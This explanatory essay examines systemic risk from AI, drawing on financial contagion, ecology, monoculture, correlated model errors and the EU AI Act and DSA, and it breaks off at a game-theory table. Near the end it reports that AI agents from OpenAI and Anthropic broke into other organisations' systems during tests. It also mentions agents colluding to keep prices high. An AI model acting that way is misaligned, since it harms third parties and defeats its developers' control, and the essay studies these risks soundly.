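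The repository defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Most of the harm from such a race comes from the systems it produces, and the same harm could also be counted under misalignment, dangerous capabilities or cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risks overlap or interact. The 16.6% therefore cannot be added to the figures for the other risks, and it is hard to say what share of the total danger it represents.

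The severity scale causes a different problem for social effects. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as a catastrophe, even in a future that went well for society as a whole. Inequality and unemployment was one of five risks whose probability of catastrophe stayed above 10% with mitigation. Some of that probability may reflect a costly transition rather than a ruined economy.

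The probabilities may generally be too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that their participants were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. They add that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists in earlier studies often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did.

The figure for competition fell from 16.6% to about 7%, but Saeri and colleagues cannot tell whether participants thought the problem easy to reduce or whether a high figure had further to fall. The scenario also assumes that organisations and governments make the effort. In a race, the difficulty is getting them to do so when their rivals may not, so part of the improvement may come from assuming that they will.

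For nearly all 24 risks, participants assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' view that structural risks are hard for a developer to address, because a developer can be responsible for a risk that it cannot remove alone. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action is not enough, because a company that slows down bears the losses while everyone shares the benefit. One participant denied that developers have any responsibility for unemployment, arguing that makers of solar cells do not owe coal miners new jobs. In this participant's view, mine owners, unions and governments have to look after the miners, and companies that replace their staff with chatbots have to look after those staff.

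## Systemic risk in finance, ecology and complex systems

Systemic risk has a narrower meaning in finance than in several AI reports, which list broad social effects under that name. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes two well-known definitions. Kaufman and Scott define systemic risk generally, as the risk that a whole system breaks down. The second definition, which the paper credits to the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, describes a mechanism in which one event sets off a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Mass unemployment would meet neither definition if the labour market kept working but needed fewer people.

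### How failure spreads between banks

Banks can bring each other down in three ways. A bank that cannot repay its debts causes losses for its lenders (direct exposure). Banks that hold the same kind of asset all lose money when its price falls, even if none has lent to another (common exposure). Depositors and lenders who cannot tell sound banks from unsound ones withdraw their money from both (loss of confidence).

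All three contributed to the crisis of September 2008. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, had to write off $785 million of Lehman's debt. Investors then pulled their money out of other funds, including some that held no Lehman debt. Meanwhile, banks in America and Europe held similar securities backed by US mortgages, and each forced sale lowered the value of the other banks' holdings.

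Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, showed that having more links to other banks can reduce a bank's danger as well as increase it. In their simulations, each bank lends 20% of its assets to other banks and has capital worth 4% of its assets to absorb losses. A bank that divides its lending equally among four others lends 5% of its assets to each, so it fails if one of them fails and repays nothing. A bank with ten borrowers lends only 2% to each, so it would survive one such failure but not three.

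Dense lending links between banks spread a small loss so thinly that no bank fails. But if several banks fail at once, most of the others have probably lent to more than one of them, and the same links spread the failures throughout the network. In the densely linked networks that Gai and Kapadia simulated, contagion was rare but could bring down almost every bank when it occurred. A long record of surviving small shocks is therefore poor evidence that such a network would survive a large one.

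In *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May argued that a bank makes itself safer by spreading its money over many kinds of asset, but that if every bank does this, they all end up with much the same portfolio. Because of this common exposure, a shock that causes one bank to fail may cause them all to fail. AI could create a similar risk if each hospital or firm sensibly chose the most reliable model and they all came to depend on the same one.

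### May's criterion

May had studied the stability of complex systems since the 1970s, when many ecologists believed that ecosystems with more species and more links were more stable. In *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972), May examined a system of S parts. Left alone, each part returns to its resting level at a rate of 1. Any part affects any other with probability C, the connectance. The strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If S is large, small disturbances almost certainly die out when

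σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly grow when the left side is above 1.

Each part receives about SC influences. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows only with the square root of their number. The 1 on the right is the rate at which each part recovers on its own. With C = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, σ√(SC) is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, for a system of 100 parts, which is stable, and 0.3 × √20, or 1.34, for a system of 200 parts, which is unstable. The limit is about 111 parts. Halving the connectance, C, would make the 200-part system stable.

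The criterion assumes that the system has a resting state, disturbances are small, every part recovers at the same rate, and the links are random. Real links usually follow a pattern, which can raise or lower the limit. Allesina and Tang (2012) calculated in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* that the limit rises from 1 to about 2.75 if every link joins a predator to its prey, so the system of 200 would be stable. It falls to about 0.61 if the links are a mixture of competition and mutual benefit, so even the system of 100 would be unstable.

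For AI, the criterion is mainly a reason to doubt that systems that are each safe when tested alone will also be safe as a network. It cannot yet be used for forecasting, because no one knows what value σ would have for the companies, models and users that make up such a network. It also doesn't predict whether a growing disturbance would lead to collapse or to another stable state.

### Accidents nobody can follow in time

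The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion from industrial accidents. *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Perrow called such systems interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot see at the time.

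A system is tightly coupled if a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow considered dams tightly coupled but fairly simple. He considered universities complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to correct mistakes. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, however careful the staff. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

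Perrow's two properties are hard to measure, and it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?*, argued that even Perrow's main example does not fit the theory. A similar valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, eighteen months earlier, and the industry had failed to act on the warning. Still, the theory implies that where one automated AI system acts on another's output within seconds, a delay or a human check between them may do more good than a further automated safeguard.

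### Warnings before a tipping point

*Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes a sign that many different systems might share before a sudden collapse. As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Its state today therefore resembles its state yesterday more closely, and its fluctuations grow. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) tested this by gradually adding predatory fish to a lake, and the signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

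These warning signals can fail in well-known ways. A large shock can push a system past a tipping point without any prior slowdown in its recovery, and fluctuations can grow simply because the weather or the market has become more volatile. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed that researchers who study only records that end in collapse will find apparent warnings even in systems that collapsed by chance. In stock markets, Guttal and colleagues (2016) found larger fluctuations before major crashes but no slower recovery. The method also needs a long series of regular measurements from a system whose basic workings stay the same, which is hard to get from AI because the industry replaces its models every few months.

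### When a better algorithm makes decisions worse

Writers on AI have developed the idea of common exposure furthest, under the name algorithmic monoculture, which means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop if every field holds the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock that makes the shared algorithm fail.

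A small example, worked out here with one of the ranking models they use, illustrates their argument. Two firms each have one job to fill. Three people apply, and only the best applicant is worth anything to either firm. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. A firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. A firm's own ranking puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, compared with 60% for the algorithm's.

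| Rankings used | Chance that each firm hires the best applicant | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 44.2% each | 88.4% |
| One uses the algorithm | 46.0% with the algorithm, 43.3% without | 89.3% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43.7% each | 87.3% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if neither had. If the shared ranking puts the best applicant last, both firms miss that person. With separate rankings, the firm that hires second may notice someone the first overlooked.

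The example also shows why an incentive problem can fail the single-actor test. Either firm could undo the loss by returning to its own ranking, but it would then hire worse people on average.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy in ranking candidates, there is a more accurate algorithm that two firms will both adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. The proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking.

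The losses in their examples are modest. In one case with three candidates, the firms lost about 4% of the value they would have had from human rankings. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The conditions also fail in some standard models of ranking. In one, monoculture has no effect. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy.

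Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that independent human judgement is an unrealistic comparison, because recruiters share prejudices too. They add that a single algorithm could combine the information that many separate ones would use, though this may cost too much in practice. They are more persuaded by the objection that a shared algorithm may keep choosing familiar kinds of candidate and never learn that others are good.

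They also cite a result that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. That limit still allows a large loss, but they expect the loss to be much smaller outside unusual cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

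Another worry is that the same people will be rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) studied about 4 million applications that one company's algorithms screened between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. Applicants would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of a recommended rejection from every position below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

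These algorithms scored people's performance in online games and were not language models. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a comparison of 50 language models on six prediction tasks, found that the models were similar but that they rarely all rejected the same person. Hedden and Raghavan add that if the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture changes who is unemployed rather than how many. Universal rejection can be a serious injustice to the person rejected, but it is not a breakdown of the labour market.

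### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Buying AI models from several suppliers protects an economy only if the models fail on different occasions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

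Models' answers may be more correlated than random guessing would predict because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that most of this excess correlation disappeared after adjusting for each question's difficulty. However, the study had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot common to all the models would look like a hard question. OpenAI's models seemed independent of one another when the analysis included only them, but correlated when it also included other companies' models. Jo and colleagues could not determine whether hard questions or shared blind spots explained the correlation.

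The answer affects the remedy, since a different supplier helps with a shared blind spot but not with a question that defeats everyone. For people who rely on the models, the failures coincide either way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of shared error is

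p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, there are 9.8% of false claims that both accept. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 4.2%. Accuracy matters more than variety in this example, and measurements by Gorbett and colleagues are consistent with this. When they paired models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method, but the shared error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, the shared error rate rose slightly.

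Better models could still make the system more like a densely linked banking network if their errors became more correlated. If each model's error rate fell to 10% but the correlation rose to 0.6, 6.4% of false claims would get past both models. Shared errors would be rarer than before, but the second model would miss 64% of the first one's errors, up from 49%.

Adding more models to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families vote on how the two sentences in each pair relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

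Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail at once. Chen (2026) tested this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* with the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks used before 2008 to estimate how many loans in a bundle would default together. For 67 models on mathematics problems, the copula predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. The result rests on only 17 problems, but the same kind of underestimate made bundles of mortgages look safe.

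### When AI systems act on one another's output

Shared mistakes can occur without the kind of chain in Schwarcz's definition, but such a chain becomes possible when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, pass work or information to each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the resulting failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but act in incompatible ways, and they collude when they cooperate against the interests of others, for example by keeping prices high. The report also discusses seven factors that make such failures more likely, including network effects, selection pressures and destabilising dynamics.

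Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, consider how these failures could affect a whole society. They concentrate on emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between a system's parts and cannot be deduced from any part alone. Feedback between the parts and the whole can keep a system stable if some of it reinforces a change and some counteracts it. If all of it reinforces the change, the change can grow uncontrollably. For instance, models that train on web pages written by other models may produce worse text, which later models then learn from.

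Darius and colleagues draw most of their evidence from scenarios. In one, AI agents trading electricity on a smart grid could make prices swing by all buying or selling at once, or could learn to keep prices high without any agreement. In another, agents that handle welfare cases gradually develop an unofficial system for scoring citizens. The paper also cites an experiment by Larooij and Törnberg, who filled a small simulated social network with AI agents. Echo chambers formed even without human users or an algorithm recommending posts.

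The scenarios show how such failures could happen but not how likely they are. Darius and colleagues define systemic risk broadly enough to include serious damage to social values, so the welfare scenario counts even if the welfare system keeps running. The electricity scenario is closer to what systemic risk means in finance, because power grids have physical limits and a local fault can black out a wide area.

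### What finance can measure

Banks report their assets, liabilities and capital, and supervisors can often see who has lent to whom. For publicly traded banks, economists can also estimate how closely a bank's distress coincides with distress in the rest of the financial system. One widely used index is CoVaR, which Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016) developed from an older measure, value at risk. A system's value at risk is the loss it exceeds only in, say, the worst 1% of weeks. CoVaR is the system's value at risk in weeks when a particular bank is in distress. If the system's value at risk is 5% when the bank is in its normal state and 8% when the bank is in distress, the bank's estimated contribution to systemic risk is three percentage points.

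CoVaR measures association, so it cannot show whether the bank caused the trouble or suffered from it. It can also be low during a boom, when prices are calm but debts are building up. Still, regulators can use it to compare banks with one another and over time.

AI has no comparable index, and most of the data for one do not exist. The nearest equivalent to the correlation between banks' losses is the correlation between models' errors, but researchers measure that mostly on test questions, where a wrong answer has no consequences. To estimate the damage from a shared failure, they would need to know which organisations use which model, for which decisions, and how quickly each organisation could switch to another model. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, which provide some of this information for one industry.

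Also, no one measures AI's equivalent of bank capital, the reserve that lets an organisation keep working when its model fails. In many organisations, that reserve is the staff who can do the job without the model. The ten firms that stopped training beginners would have used up this reserve without the loss appearing on their balance sheets.

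## What systemic risk means in EU law

European Union (EU) law obliges some companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The AI Act of 2024 uses the term for certain dangers of the most capable AI models, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 uses it for certain harms from very large online platforms. Economists use it differently, to mean the breakdown of a whole system.

EU lawmakers added this category after the AI Act was first proposed. As Kutterer (2024) recounts in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by how risky its uses were, banning some uses and setting strict rules for others. That is hard to do for a general-purpose model, which has no single use. National governments and the European Parliament later added a separate chapter on such models. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the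 Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

### The definition in the AI Act

Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
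- It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model to the products and services that other companies build on it.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever someone releases a more capable model.

None of the three conditions mentions a system that might break down. The value chain condition comes closest to the financial idea of systemic risk, but it concerns risks that spread from a supplier to its customers, whereas banks can also bring down other banks. The examples in the Act's preamble, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces, include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

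### Which models are covered

Under Article 51, a model falls into the regulated class if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission explains in its FAQ that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that number in about twelve days.

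A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criteria, or of learning that it will. According to EY (2025), the company may argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. This fits Hacker and colleagues' reading of Article 51, in which high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, since a very capable model might have nearly perfect safeguards.

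All providers of general-purpose models have duties about documentation and copyright. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test those models (including by trying to provoke unwanted behaviour), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not tell a company which risks to test for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign it voluntarily as a way of showing that they comply. Its part on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

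- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model makes it much easier to carry out attacks with such weapons, or makes attacks or accidents much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

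For each risk, a signatory describes scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also defines capability tiers in advance and decides which tiers it can accept and with what safeguards. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and must report its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

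These four risks would mostly fall outside the "systemic" category in other reports. Bengio and colleagues, for example, would count help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation as malicious use and an uncontrollable model as a malfunction. The four are not structural by the single-actor test either, because a single developer with a model well ahead of the others could make a large difference to any of them.

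Signatories must also list other risks that might be systemic, drawing on examples in the appendix. The examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes, as well as risks from concentration of power. Signatories then consider the nature and sources of each risk and decide whether it is systemic under the Act's three conditions.

Here the appendix comes closer to the general sense of systemic risk, because its criteria include whether a harm could set off a chain reaction, happen too fast for a response or be impossible to reverse. It also lists collusion, poor coordination and other interactions between AI models as possible sources of risk. Chain reactions, speed and irreversibility contribute to the assessment, but a risk can be systemic without them, and one that has them all must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

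How providers must treat a risk such as discrimination depends on which of the Code's lists it is on. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, sorted the risks mentioned in the Act into four groups, including harmful bias and discrimination. The final Code lists discrimination among the examples for further assessment, and providers have more freedom to conclude that it is not systemic than they do for risks under the Code's four headings. The Commission may take a broader view than those headings suggest. In July 2026, when it announced the start of enforcement, it included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

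### Platforms with 45 million users

The DSA has no definition of systemic risk. It applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They must assess four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
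- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

They must also examine how their own design contributes, especially the algorithms that recommend posts.

The number of users is easier to check than a capability, and it measures how many people a fault could reach. A platform also stays in the regulated class when a rival develops better technology. The DSA's open list of risks is flexible, but critics cited by Hacker and colleagues object that it leaves the meaning of systemic risk to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. Hacker and colleagues still think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act.

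The AI Act and the DSA both apply when a platform builds in a generative model. Under the AI Act's preamble, a platform that manages its risks under the DSA is presumed to have met the corresponding duties for the model, unless significant new risks appear. Hacker and colleagues argue that this works only if someone assesses the model and the platform together. Their example is Grok, a chatbot on the social network X. It produced sexualised images of people without their consent, and X gave those images a large audience.

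### Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh's criticism

Hacker and colleagues propose their own four criteria for systemic risk, drawn from research on finance, nuclear safety and complex systems. They consider how much of a system the harm affects, whether it damages something collective beyond the sum of individual losses, whether it may be irreversible, and whether complex links let it spread in ways that are hard to predict. For example, ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children. This seriously harmed him, but they would not call it systemic unless such errors became common enough to damage public trust in information.

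They also distinguish four levels at which AI could cause such harm:

| Level | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many services depend on one model | One model's bias affects hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Similar models fail together or react to one another | Trading models all sell at once |
| Model and platform | A platform amplifies what a model produces | Grok's images on X |
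| Model and institution | An authority builds a model into its decisions | Predictive policing repeats past bias |

The AI Act is least suited to risks that arise across several models, because its duties apply to each provider and its own model. If ten models each have an acceptable error rate but make the same errors, every provider might pass its own assessment. The Code of Practice refers to interactions between models, which gives providers a reason to look for such problems, but a provider cannot measure them without information about its rivals' models and customers.

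#### Three ways to read "specific"

Their main objection is to the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. "Risk" could mean a category of risk, such as cyberattacks. But older models can also help with cyberattacks, discrimination and disinformation, so this reading would exclude many of the risks the Act seems meant to cover.

It could instead refer to the level of risk. Help with biological weapons would then count if the most advanced models increased the danger much more than older ones, even though older models also offered some help. The Act's definition of risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm favours this reading, as does its preamble, which describes systemic risk as growing with capability.

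The broadest reading covers any capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models have it too. Writing text would qualify, and so might hallucinations, the false statements that models produce. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this result, but they conclude that the law does not support it, because the AI Office's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as found only in the most advanced models. They therefore accept the reading based on the level of risk.

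Oddly, that reading excludes a harm that older models cause just as often. Suppose old and new models alike treat one job applicant in twenty unfairly, while the newest model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Only the risk of an attack would meet the condition, however many applicants suffered. A risk's status can also change when the danger does not, because a model that is among the most advanced this year may not be next year, even if people use it in the same way. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem".

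#### Large-scale discrimination

Discrimination is the hardest case for their reading, because the studies they cite disagree about whether more advanced models are more biased. Some training methods reduce explicit bias, but implicit bias seems to increase with model size in two model families. They still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk under the Act, because companies use the most advanced models more widely and people trust these models more.

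The argument is weaker than their general criticism. Wide use shows reach, which under Article 3(65) helps to show an impact on the market, but not that a risk is specific to a capability. If a company could discriminate just as widely with last year's model, the newest capabilities would not add to the risk. The part about trust is better, since people may be persuaded to rely on a more capable model's judgement, but that would need evidence.

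Hacker and colleagues also object to the condition about the Union market. Discrimination meets it fairly easily, because biased hiring keeps people out of jobs they could do well and biased lending denies them capital. Other harms to rights or democracy may have little measurable effect on trade. They suggest reading "market" to include the rights that EU law protects within it, and eventually deleting the condition. They point out that the DSA rests on the same EU power over the internal market but has no such condition.

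The three cases they examine come out as follows on their reading of each law:

| Harm | DSA | AI Act | Their own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Covered by name | Covered, though the evidence is mixed | Systemic |
| Hallucinations | Covered if a very large platform or search engine uses the model | Doubtful, because better models hallucinate less | Systemic if widespread |
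| Environmental damage | Covered on a broad reading | Covered, because advanced models use far more energy | Systemic |

All three harms are systemic by these criteria, so it is unclear what the criteria exclude besides isolated errors. The criteria have no thresholds for scale or irreversibility, so a regulator would still need to set them.

### Whom to regulate and what to assess

A defender of the Act could say that its definition is meant to select a few companies for demanding duties, not to cover every harm to society. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They based this on the definition, which requires the risk to be specific to frontier capabilities.

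Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may want to regulate only some companies, for example to spare small firms or to focus on the most likely sources of harm. They object that the Act builds this choice into its definition of systemic risk. They would define systemic risk broadly and state separately which models are subject to Article 55.

This would make a practical difference even if the list of companies stayed the same, because the definition also determines what a listed company has to assess. The developer of the world's most capable model may leave a serious harm out of its assessment if older models cause that harm just as often. The small number of providers the chairs refer to is a good reason for a narrow Article 51, but not for letting those providers ignore a harm they could reduce.

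### How well compute measures capability

The chairs worried that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would soon cover too many models. It covered a handful when the Act passed, but estimates suggested that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. The chairs asked the Commission to raise the threshold, to make it easier for companies to contest the presumption, or to consider thresholds based on capability. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

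Hacker and colleagues note that better training methods had also cast doubt on the threshold before anyone had properly applied it. They point to advances in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and in the efficient use of compute. They add that such a threshold may miss smaller systems built deep into critical infrastructure, while catching large models that few institutions depend on.

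As long as algorithms keep improving, compute is a poor way to compare models from different years. Suppose algorithms make training three times as efficient every year. After two years, a developer could use about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that had taken 10²⁵. The new model would be equally useful to someone planning an attack, but the Act would not presume that it had high-impact capabilities. If the most advanced models had improved by then, it might not meet the Act's definition of those capabilities either. A fixed capability threshold for each danger would avoid this problem, but someone would have to run and check the tests.

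A much smaller, specialised model can raise the same problem. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biology model with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable values), meets many of the criteria associated with systemic risk. The Act covers only models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and it is unclear whether different tasks within biology are enough. ESM3 does exceed the billion parameters that the Act's preamble treats as a sign of generality.

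In an open letter, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to develop ways to verify these claims, including those about compute (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

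The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to more than thirty providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), and some concerned copyright and transparency rather than safety. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

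In October the AI Office began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed over the summer that their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies, and that formal investigations could open that month.

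The incidents match two of the Code's four risks, loss of control and cyber offence. They also suit a law aimed at individual providers, because each company could probably have prevented its own by isolating its tests properly. Such a law is less able to address competition between the companies. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that EU officials have warned that fierce competition is leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing, and are seeking an international agreement on AI.

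The AI Office may also be understaffed. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the Office's safety unit.

The AI omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, appears to have left the definition of systemic risk and the substance of Articles 51 and 55 unchanged. It postponed many rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned some further uses. It also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems when the same developer made the system and its underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the main changes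 as adjustments to deadlines and supervisors' powers.

### The ten firms under both laws

A useful test of both laws is the case of the ten firms that replaced their trainees with a general-purpose model and so ran out of experts fifteen years later. If the firms were in the EU and training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the model's provider would presumably have duties under Article 55. Those duties would cover the loss of expertise only if it qualified as a systemic risk.

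The condition about high-impact capabilities is the hardest to meet. If an older, cheaper model can also do the trainees' work, the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. If only the newest models can do it, the condition might hold at first, but other models would probably match them long before the last experts retired.

If only one minor trade lost its experts, the effect on the market would be too small to count as a systemic risk, but it could be large if medicine, engineering and law lost theirs too. The Act's concern with markets would help bring that case within the definition, since a shortage of skilled workers is an economic harm. The harm could also spread along the value chain if software companies built the model into products for many trades. But the products would only give firms the opportunity to stop training workers. Each firm would do so because its rivals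 could save money in the same way, and testing the model would reveal little about that competitive pressure.

The shortage is not among the Code's four specified risks. A provider could consider it under economic security and might decide that it was systemic, but the Code's measures would be of limited use. If the provider restricted access to the model or made it refuse some tasks, the firms could switch to another provider. Even if every provider covered by Article 55 cooperated, a model below the threshold might do the work well enough. The Act's rules for high-risk uses in employment would not help either, because they cover AI that selects, manages or assesses workers, not AI that does their work.

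The DSA would not apply to a model that firms buy as office software. If they used it through a search engine or platform with 45 million users, the provider would have to assess the service's effects on fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes access to vocational training, so a lawyer could argue that it covers the lost training places. But the DSA covers risks from the design, operation or use of the service, and the provider could answer that the firms themselves had decided to stop training. Neither law lets the Commission make all ten firms take on trainees again.

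## Multipolar traps and Moloch

The ten firms might not need a law to start training again. That depends on what each of them gains or loses by it.

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several competitors each make their best move and end up with a result that all of them like less than an available alternative. A move can be best whatever the others do, or best only because of what the others are doing, and either could be true of the ten firms.

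### Two versions of the trainee case

Suppose that training its staff costs a firm 10 and produces 20, which the ten firms share equally because staff move between them. Each firm then gets 2 from every firm that trains, including itself.

| What the other nine do | Payoff if this firm trains | Payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None of them trains | −8 | 0 |
| All of them train | 10 | 18 |

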